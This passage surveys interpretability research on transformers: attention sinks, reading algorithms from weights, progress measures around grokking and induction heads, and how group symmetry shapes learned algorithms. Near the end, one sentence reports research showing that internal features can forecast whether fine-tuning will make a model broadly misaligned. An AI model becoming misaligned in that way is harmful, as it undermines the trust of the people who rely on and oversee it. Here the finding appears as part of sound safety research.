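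The size of the remainder is an unreliable guide to how much is missing. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the four massive activations make up over 95% of the total squared size of the 40,000 numbers. Unless researchers leave out the tokens where these occur, a dictionary could reproduce the constants, miss nearly everything about the text, and still appear to explain most of the activations. A small remainder doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Barez and colleagues list other ways sparse autoencoders fail, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random seed.

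Later layers may also remove a feature before it has much effect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, in ordinary use and without any ablation. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and visible by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. A sparse autoencoder might therefore find a feature in one layer's output that the next layer removes.

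### A toy built to reproduce attention sinks

The modular addition network lacks these phenomena, but other small networks might have them. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) started with attention sinks in language models and designed a task to produce them.

The task, called bigram-backcopy, uses sequences of characters that begin with a start token. Normally the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. But "t", "e" and the space are triggers, and the next character after a trigger is a copy of the character before the trigger. For example, "at" is followed by "a". A network therefore needs to use the character before the current one only when the current one is a trigger.

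Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on this task. The MLP learned the character probabilities and the head learned to copy. After the three trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character. After any other character, it attended mostly to the start token, whose vector added very little. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected.

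They then explained why training produces this pattern. When the MLP already predicts the next character correctly, anything the head adds from earlier characters makes the prediction worse. Training therefore moves attention to the start token if its vector is small, and shrinks that vector further once it receives most of the attention. In a simplified version of the network, where the start token's vector is held small and constant, they prove that its attention score α grows with training time t roughly as

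$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

The attention that still goes outside the sink is then roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so halving it takes about four times as much training. This explains why the sink kept getting stronger long after the network had learned the task.

If this account is right, a head that can output nothing should not need a sink. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax, the function that makes attention weights add up to 1, with ReLU. The network learned the task and no sink formed. In softmax networks with at least three layers, the start token also developed a very large residual-stream vector. Changing the optimizer from Adam to plain gradient descent removed this vector but left the sink. These toy experiments therefore separated the sink from the large vector before the 2026 study did so in much larger models.

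Finally, they checked their predictions in language models. In Llama 2 7B, they found a head that attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Disabling it made the model much worse at predicting code and hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. They also followed layer 24 of OLMo-7B through training:

| Property of the sink token | Proved for a simplified network | Seen in the toy | Seen in OLMo-7B |
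|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score grows with the logarithm of training time | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| The vector it adds through attention shrinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residual-stream vector grows steadily | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
| Other tokens all give it nearly the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the most impressive because Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier report of that property in language models. Barbero and colleagues later described a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. They identified it as a real example of the bigram-backcopy task.

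The proof also allows stable solutions without strong sinks, so it does not fully explain why trained networks develop them. Guo and colleagues tested ReLU attention only in the toy network. The 2026 study came closer to testing the same idea at scale. It added gates that let each head reduce its output depending on the current token, and the sinks disappeared with little effect on how well the model predicted text.

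Modular addition could not have produced this result, because its network needs attention for every input, so switching a head off would never help. Bigram-backcopy is hardly more complicated, but it makes a head useful only some of the time, which is the one condition that matters. I think choosing a toy task for a condition like this is better than choosing one for its elegant mathematics. Researchers have to notice the phenomenon in a language model first, though, and the approach works best when the cause fits in a small network. A large store of unrelated facts doesn't fit, because the difficulty comes from how many there are.

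## Can an algorithm be read from the weights of a larger model?

Researchers learn most of what they know about language models by running them on selected prompts, so they can miss what a part of the model does on other prompts. Weight-based analysis infers what a network computes from its weights, which are the same for every prompt, instead of from its activations on sample inputs. For example, Nanda and colleagues could rebuild the modular addition network's neuron-to-logit matrix from ten waves, and that result holds whichever numbers the network is adding. If weight-based analysis worked on a language model, its conclusions would also apply to text that nobody had thought to test.

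### From tokens to tokens

A raw weight is hard to interpret because it usually connects one unlabelled coordinate to another. In their 2021 framework for transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues address this by multiplying the matrices along a path until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens. The simplest path runs directly from the embedding matrix $W_E$ to the unembedding matrix $W_U$. For each current token, the product $W_UW_E$ gives the amount this path adds to the logit of every possible next token.

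An attention head has four matrices. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn each position's vector into a query and a key, and the head attends most where a query and a key match best. $W_V$ selects the information to copy, and $W_O$ writes it to the residual stream. Since the matrices act in pairs, two products describe the head:

$$\text{query-key: } W_E^{T}W_Q^{T}W_KW_E \qquad\qquad \text{output-value: } W_UW_OW_VW_E$$

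The query-key table gives a score for how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The output-value table shows how attending to a particular token changes every logit.

Apart from its handling of position, a one-layer transformer without MLPs consists of these tables and the direct path. Elhage and colleagues used the tables to explain a kind of mistake the model makes. Suppose a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. One table links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the other links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Because neither table covers all three words, the head also has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

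Even here, the understanding is limited. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a large database, where the procedure is clear but nobody could hold the contents in their head. The query-key table also doesn't determine attention on its own, because the share of attention a token gets depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text.

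### Where the multiplication stops

MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are the main obstacle to reading an algorithm from the weights. If a neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, the path through it has a weight of 6 when the neuron is on and 0 when ReLU switches it off. Whether the neuron is on depends on all its inputs, so the path has no single weight to read. The neuron-to-logit matrix in the modular addition network avoids this problem because it acts on the neurons' outputs, after ReLU has been applied.

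Layer normalization does less damage, since the weights still give each path's direction, though not its strength.

Each added layer multiplies the number of paths through a model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. If information can pass through one head or none in each layer, there are $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, even ignoring the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads contributed little in a two-layer model, but suspected that such paths matter more in larger models.

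### Connections that serve no purpose

Even if researchers knew every feature, superposition would still make some of the weights between them misleading. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows this with the kind of network that arranges five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Multiplying out that network's weights gives $W^TW$, the direct connections between features. The network only has to reproduce each feature, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. But if the feature directions have length 1, the 20 connections between different features are all either 0.31 or −0.81. Someone who saw a connection of −0.81 might conclude that one feature inhibits the other, although the two are unrelated.

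Interference weights are connections that don't help the model and may harm it, but exist because the features have to pass through too few dimensions. They can be especially large between features that never occur together, because training has little reason to reduce interference between them. Olah and colleagues built a toy model with two sets of 100 features, in which each input drew on only one set. Connections between the sets varied more than connections within them, and some were very large and negative.

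In a more realistic toy model, the useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so researchers can't simply ignore small weights. They could test each connection directly by removing it and checking whether the loss rises, but with ten million features there would be 100 trillion connections to test.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson chose a model small enough for such tests, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using a dictionary of features. They then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, features and logits, which produced about 331 million connections.

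The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". But on the direct path, the largest connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one, but it persists because other paths usually outweigh it.

Reading a single path can also mislead when another path cancels it. One feature responds strongly only to line breaks, but its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, carries almost the opposite position signal, so the two add up to a nearly constant value. The feature separates line breaks from other whitespace because other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights and so need much more input from attention to activate it.

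Turner and colleagues then ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 but left about 99 million connections, 34 times as many as the model has parameters. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample helped at least slightly. A more hopeful estimate is that 2.4% of connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but it adds up their individual benefits and ignores how they interact. Turner and colleagues suspect that progress requires a better set of features, not a better way to rank connections.

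The ranking also loses part of the advantage of studying weights, because it depends on the text used to calculate it. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens, and a connection that hardly matters on that text could matter on other text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

### Removing the nonlinearity

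Developers could instead build networks with more readable weights. Pearce and colleagues (2024) propose bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of readings as Llama's MLPs do, but without the nonlinear function. Every output of such a layer is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

$$y=\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}\,x_ix_j=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

A researcher can compute the table $B$ from the weights alone, without knowing which neurons are on. The second form uses standard linear algebra to split $B$ into perpendicular directions $q_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, so the researcher can start with the strongest. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ becomes $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. Fourier multiplication needs this kind of product, which a ReLU network can only approximate.

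Bilinear layers remove only one of the obstacles. Attention, normalization and interference remain. The formulas also grow quickly with depth, since two stacked layers involve products of up to four inputs and three layers up to eight. Developers have to train a model with bilinear layers, just as they have to train a weight-sparse transformer to have mostly zero weights, so neither approach makes the weights of an existing model readable.

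### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition keeps the existing model and looks for better units than neurons and heads. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for each input. Braun and colleagues introduced a version in 2025 that required a lot of computing resources because every component was as large as the whole network. A successor from the same year, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, used much smaller components, and researchers applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

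Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, each as

$$W=\Delta+\sum_c u_cv_c^{T}$$

Each component reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the components leave out. A separate network estimates each component's importance for each token, $g_c$, between 0 and 1. The method then trains the components and this network to minimize

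$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ measure how much the model's predictions change when each component is multiplied by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. Unimportant components can therefore be on, off or anything in between. One term picks the $m_c$ at random, and the other searches for the most damaging choice.
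- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}=\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$, averaged over tokens, limits how many components each token needs.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\sum_c g_c^{\,p}\log_2(1+N_c)$, also averaged over tokens, discourages components that combine unrelated jobs. Here $N_c$ is the component's total $g_c^{\,p}$ over a batch of text.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ keeps the remainder small.

The adversarial search prevents a trivial solution in which every training example gets its own component, marked as important for that example only. With all other components off, the model's predictions would be perfect, but the components would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about the model. This solution scores badly because the search can turn some of the other components partly on, and that would ruin the predictions.

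The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 components, with an average of 205 per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method up to eight times as much capacity, the number of components in use barely changed, which suggests that the method doesn't produce ever narrower components. When only the important components are on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

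These components make the query-key analysis work in a larger model. Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied pairs of query and key components, including the rotation that the model uses to encode the distance between tokens. In several heads, one pair scored high for nearby tokens and low or negative for distant ones, which suggested that it directs attention to recent tokens. They needed activations only to determine the signs of these scores. When they removed query components one at a time, only removing this pair's query component caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. This is a success for weight-based analysis, though attending to recent tokens is about the simplest behaviour that attention can have.

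Explaining a complete prediction is much harder. When the prompt is an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model correctly predicts a closing bracket. Fourteen components are enough to reproduce this prediction, but the prediction fails completely when an adversary chooses which of the other components to turn on. A set of 158 components holds up better. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the influence among these components on individual prompts, so they did not read the circuit from the weights alone. The whole decomposition also has limited robustness, since its predictions stay fairly close to the model's after 20 steps of adversarial search but not after 160.

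### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) found in *Weights Read and Write Features* that this method worked poorly on larger models. They decomposed one matrix from each of three models and used a language model to test the results. It was given four examples that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

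| Model | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues trained both versions themselves, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Their own method requires the components to reproduce the matrix's immediate output $y$, not the model's final predictions:

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c^{T}x)\,u_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2$$

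Here each $g_c$ is 1 if a matching feature is active in the residual stream, $r$, and 0 otherwise. The second term makes those features reconstruct $r$ as $\hat r$, much as a sparse autoencoder would.

They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and found components that match known steps in the circuit it uses to predict names. Deleting one pair of query and key components from an inhibition head's weights suppressed most of that head's attention to the repeated name. However, they already knew which heads to examine and what those heads do.

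In scaling up the method, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that components add up to the original weights and that predictions survive any combination of removals, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components therefore describe what a matrix does on the training text, but not necessarily what it does on unfamiliar text.

### Correct networks with arbitrary-looking parts

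A more basic objection is that an individual part of a network may have no meaning on its own. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. The networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not show the expected attention pattern, in which the second layer attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. On one test sequence, the average difference between attention patterns from networks trained with different random seeds was 2.2, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Networks forced to attend equally to every earlier token exceeded 99% accuracy.

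This is possible because the task puts few constraints on attention. A pair of brackets that has already closed is irrelevant to what comes next, so its two contributions should cancel. If they left even a small remainder, enough repetitions of the pair would drown out the bracket that is still open. For a class of two-layer networks, Wen and colleagues prove that perfect predictions at every length require

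$$(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}})^{T}\,W_K^{T}W_Q\,(e_1-e_2)=0$$

where $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are its outputs for any two closing brackets. Many attention patterns satisfy this, including completely uniform ones.

They also prove that no single weight matrix is enough to determine what a transformer does. Deleting weights from a large enough random transformer in two different ways can almost always produce two networks that share any one chosen matrix but approximate different smaller transformers. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such ambiguous matrices. Training does produce varied attention patterns, but they vary much less when the design is more restricted. The average difference between seeds fell from 2.2 to 0.24 when the first layer supplied only each bracket's type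 and depth.

The objection applies to inspecting parts in isolation, and Wen and colleagues say it doesn't contradict research on whole circuits. Their balance condition is itself a weight-based analysis, because it multiplies the query and key matrices with the vectors at both ends. It also predicts behaviour on new inputs. Networks that violated the condition more did worse on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training, and a training penalty that reduced the violation improved their accuracy. So a head that looks arbitrary may belong to a correct algorithm, and researchers have to follow the paths through it to find out.

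### What has carried over

Reading an algorithm from the weights has worked in full only for very small language models without MLPs, and even there it produces tables too large for anyone to understand. In models with MLPs, researchers have had to change the architecture or learn new components from the model's behaviour on text. With those components, multiplying weights can still reveal how particular parts interact, as it did for attention to recent tokens.

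Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether their components give precise control over the model. They changed the output of one component so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, even though they had deliberately chosen a case that favoured their method. Reading a whole algorithm from the weights of an ordinary language model remains a goal.

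## Do progress measures work beyond grokking?

Even a partial account of a mechanism could be useful if it let researchers see an ability forming during training. When abilities appear suddenly, tests of a half-trained model poorly predict what the finished model can do. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly during training and tracks a mechanism before its effect shows in accuracy.

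### Where the idea came from

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the right answer is the product of the values at a few positions, which the network has to learn. If three of 50 positions matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess with two of the three right does no better than chance. Accuracy therefore stays at chance for a long time and then rises sharply.

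Barak and colleagues showed that the training signal is slightly different for the positions that matter, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. One simple sign of this is the largest change in any weight since the start, which grows while accuracy is still flat. If training were a random search, we would expect some runs to succeed early, but none of a million did. Runs that began from the same weights also finished at similar times, even when they saw different examples.

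"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" defined a progress measure as a function of the training state that predicts the time to success. This definition is stricter than the one most later research has used.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues built their two measures from the finished modular addition network. At each snapshot from training, they recorded the logits for all 12,769 pairs and used a Fourier transform to write them as a sum of waves in a and b. They then deleted some of the waves and recalculated the loss:

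- Restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves for a + b at the five key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do with Fourier multiplication alone.
- Excluded loss removes only the key frequencies and uses only the training pairs. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five should barely affect them. If the loss on those pairs rises anyway, the network has begun to rely on the general algorithm.

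| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Both measures changed thousands of epochs before accuracy on unseen pairs did. Some internal measures don't change that early. For example, the weights' concentration on a few frequencies rose sharply only during cleanup, when the network was already starting to generalize.

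Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their measures were laborious to find, were specific to one task, and could not predict when accuracy would jump. A falling restricted loss shows that the circuit is growing, but not how large it has to be before accuracy changes.

The measures also require researchers to know the final solution. The key frequencies differ from run to run, so nobody could have calculated restricted loss for this network at epoch 5,000 without knowing which five frequencies it would eventually use.

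*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* relaxes this requirement. One of its measures counts the frequencies that are at least half as strong as the strongest, without specifying in advance which ones they should be. Another compares the strength of the cosine and sine at each frequency. But the first works well for addition and the second for multiplication, so researchers still need to know what kind of solution to expect, even within modular arithmetic.

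### Induction heads

Language models can improve suddenly without grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated stretches of random tokens, using fresh data at every step. Loss fell abruptly on training and unseen data at the same time, as induction heads formed.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then finds a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. In random text, neither head is useful without the other. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is why the change is sudden. While both heads are rough, improving either one hardly lowers the loss, but as each improves, the other becomes more useful and learning accelerates.

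Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked the formation of induction heads in 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They scored each attention head on prefix matching, which is how much it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. They also measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, as the difference between its loss at the 50th and the 500th token. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period.

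To test whether the heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which don't normally form induction heads, then learned to use context, and deeper models learned it sooner. In small models, removing the heads eliminated much of the benefit of context. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and the researchers had as few as 15 training snapshots per model.

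The prefix-matching score can be measured in any transformer, unlike restricted loss, but it gives little warning because it jumps at about the same time as the model's ability to complete repeated patterns. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that accuracy on these patterns improves slightly after the score does. Accuracy lags partly because it counts only the cases where the model ranks the right token first. In the run the paper shows in detail, the right token's average rank improves at about the same time as the score.

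A sudden drop in loss may still come from gradual changes inside the network. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports such a drop as induction heads form in a small transformer. According to Barez and colleagues, the paper found that many heads develop the behaviour gradually and that their combined effect causes the sudden drop.

### Syntax in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a clearer gap between a mechanism and an ability. They trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to attend to grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Chen and colleagues measured this by using attention to guess which word each word depends on and checking the guesses against human annotations.

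This score spiked during a steep drop in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. BERT began to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones on a standard test only after the spike. When Chen and colleagues penalized attention between related words throughout training, this improvement never occurred. The result suggests that the ability depends on the attention pattern, though the penalty may also have hurt BERT directly by discouraging attention to words it needed.

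Here the early sign also appears suddenly. It comes before the grammatical ability, but researchers would need another measure to predict the sign itself. The score also didn't correlate with ability across random seeds, so researchers could not use it to tell which runs would turn out better. Suppressing the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a time, apparently because the pattern competes with other useful strategies.

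### A measure that doesn't need the mechanism

The local learning coefficient avoids the need to know a mechanism in advance. Roughly, it measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set to keep its loss low. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be their volume. For small $\epsilon$, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

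$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The low-loss region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is ½. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler solution, in the sense that it constrains the weights less. For a real network, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by moving the weights around at random near a snapshot and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

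Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this number in a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They used the points where the curve levelled off to divide training into five stages, then looked for what changed in each:

- Up to step 900, the model learned which tokens commonly follow which.
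- Up to step 6,500, it learned common phrases of three or four tokens.
- Up to step 8,500, it formed the heads that attend to the previous token.
- Up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads.
- In the last stage, they found no significant change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a follow-up, still lists its main developments as undetermined.

Hoogland and colleagues' other measurements include a good example of hidden progress. In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, though neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed this yet. The researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished model.

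Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, calculated the coefficient for one head at a time by varying only that head's weights. Heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves, and heads that had memorized more phrases had higher values. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a higher value on computer code. They predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code, and ablations supported the prediction. They had therefore used the measure to predict correctly what a head does, but not when an ability would appear.

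The coefficient has weaknesses. The theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the estimated values are accurate, though they expect the order of the heads to be right. Researchers also can't tell from a change in the coefficient alone what the model has learned, so they still have to interpret it. They can recognize a plateau only after the curve has started to move again, so the stages are much easier to find after training than during it.

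### Larger models

Researchers studying language models often face the reverse of the grokking problem, because a smooth average loss can hide many sudden changes. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a 2026 method that groups training examples by how their losses change during training. It finds concepts that a model learns abruptly with no visible effect on the average loss.

Some other jumps come only from how researchers score a model. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, the whole answer is right 11% of the time. At 95% per token, that rises to 60%. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, since others appear in continuous measures too.

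Li and colleagues proposed two measures for monitoring generalization during OLMoE's pretraining. One compares the routes that different texts take through the model's sub-networks, and the other compares how similar the chosen sub-networks are from one layer to the next. Both use only training texts on which the loss has levelled off, so developers would not have to fine-tune and test every snapshot.

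Li and colleagues report strong correlations between these measures and benchmark results. But they used only ten snapshots from one training run, and any two quantities that mostly rise during training will correlate. The measures also estimate how well a model generalizes now, so they are useful for monitoring training but don't forecast later performance.

### Forecasts

The best forecast of a mechanism's timing uses no internal measure at all. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form is approximately

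$$N = 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, which agrees with Trott's finding that simpler heads appear at similar times in models of different sizes. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to finished runs, but developers could apply it before starting a new one. It assumes text with enough repetition. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed.

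A toy model would have wrongly predicted how context length affects when induction heads emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that in a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. In the models of Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context length instead reduced the number of updates needed by about 35%, which they attribute to the extra tokens the model sees in each update.

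Researchers have also forecast abilities from behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much sooner the ability appears. They use this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability.

Internal signals have had some success in predicting the effects of fine-tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, features in a model's activations can predict whether a fine-tuned model will become broadly misaligned, and some signals are available before fine-tuning starts. These forecasts concern tendencies that a short period of further training brings out, not new abilities that emerge during pretraining. For pretraining, Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, with researchers identifying a precursor in the finished model and then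 tracing it back through saved snapshots. They report that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

The claim that gradual internal change can underlie a jump therefore holds for language models too, although the syntax result shows that the internal change can also be sudden. Restricted and excluded loss don't apply to language models because they are tied to a handful of frequencies in one network, so researchers had to design new measures for induction heads and syntax. The grokking study's measures never predicted when the toy network would generalize, so the study had no predictive method to transfer.

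## Does a task's symmetry predict what a network learns?

Symmetry might let researchers predict what a network will learn, even if they can't predict when. A symmetry is a change to the inputs that leaves a task's structure unchanged or changes the answer in a predictable way. In modular addition, for example, adding 5 to one input adds 5 to the answer, whatever the starting numbers.

A researcher who knew only this could have guessed that the network would use waves. A shifted cosine wave is a fixed mixture of the original cosine and its matching sine, by the same identity that Fourier multiplication uses to add angles. A network that stores those two values can therefore handle any shift by rotating them. For most patterns, two values are not enough. For example, a pattern that is 1 at a single number and 0 everywhere else turns into 113 different patterns as it shifts, and none is a mixture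 of the others.

### Shuffling three cards

Mathematicians call a set of reversible operations a group if doing any two in a row always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The shifts modulo 113 are a group, and so are the six ways to rearrange three cards: leaving them alone, swapping any of the three pairs, and moving all three round by one place in either direction. With cards, the order matters, because swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from doing those swaps in the opposite order.

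A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. For three cards, the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 matrices that rearrange three coordinates. These never change the sum of the coordinates, so one direction stays fixed. Removing that direction leaves a plane, in which the three cards become the corners of an equilateral triangle and the six operations become its rotations and reflections. No line in the plane stays in place under all six operations, so this representation is irreducible, meaning it can't be split into smaller ones.

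The group has two other irreducible representations, which use single numbers instead of matrices. One assigns 1 to every operation. The other, called the sign, assigns −1 to operations that take an odd number of swaps and 1 to the rest.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this theory to propose an algorithm for combining two elements, a and b, of any finite group:

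1. Turn a and b into their matrices, $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply these to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the combined operation.
3. For each candidate c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries. This total, called the character, is highest when c is the right answer.

Fourier multiplication is a special case. Each frequency is an irreducible representation made of rotations, and the character is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

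To test the algorithm on a group where order matters, Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to combine any two of the 120 permutations of five objects. The characters of two representations, the sign and the standard representation (the five-object version of the triangle), explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Keeping only those two characters lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the standard representation of the product from the neurons' output raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

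Chughtai and colleagues left a gap in step 2. They could extract the product matrices from the neurons' output, but their detailed account of how ReLU neurons do the multiplication covered only the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

### The same networks, a different algorithm

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign. A version with three cards shows what it found instead.

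Suppose a network has to combine two shuffles, and one neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in place 3. The first shuffle moves card 1 to place m, and the second moves the card in place n to place 3. So card 1 ends up in place 3 only if m and n are the same. The network gives each place a value, such as 2, 0 or −2, and the neuron subtracts the value of m from the value of n. If the result is above zero, the places differ, so the neuron fires and lowers the score of every answer that puts card 1 in place 3. ReLU discards results below zero, and other neurons have to make up for the lost information. With five cards, there are 25 possible pairings of a card and its final place, and knowing which ones hold identifies the combined shuffle.

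All the shuffles that send card 1 to a particular place form a coset. To build one, start with a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the main one. Here it contains the two operations that leave card 1 alone. Then follow each of them with the same fixed shuffle. (The evenly spaced numbers in McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition are cosets too.)

In the median network, 104 of the 128 neurons gave almost exactly the same value throughout each coset of some subgroup. Removing the other neurons usually left accuracy at 100%. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative inputs positive instead of setting them to zero, the loss fell from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. They argue that their account, unlike the matrix account, predicts this improvement.

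### Two partial descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both research teams had described part of the same mechanism. In the three-card version, the values 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of the triangle's corners when projected onto a line. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

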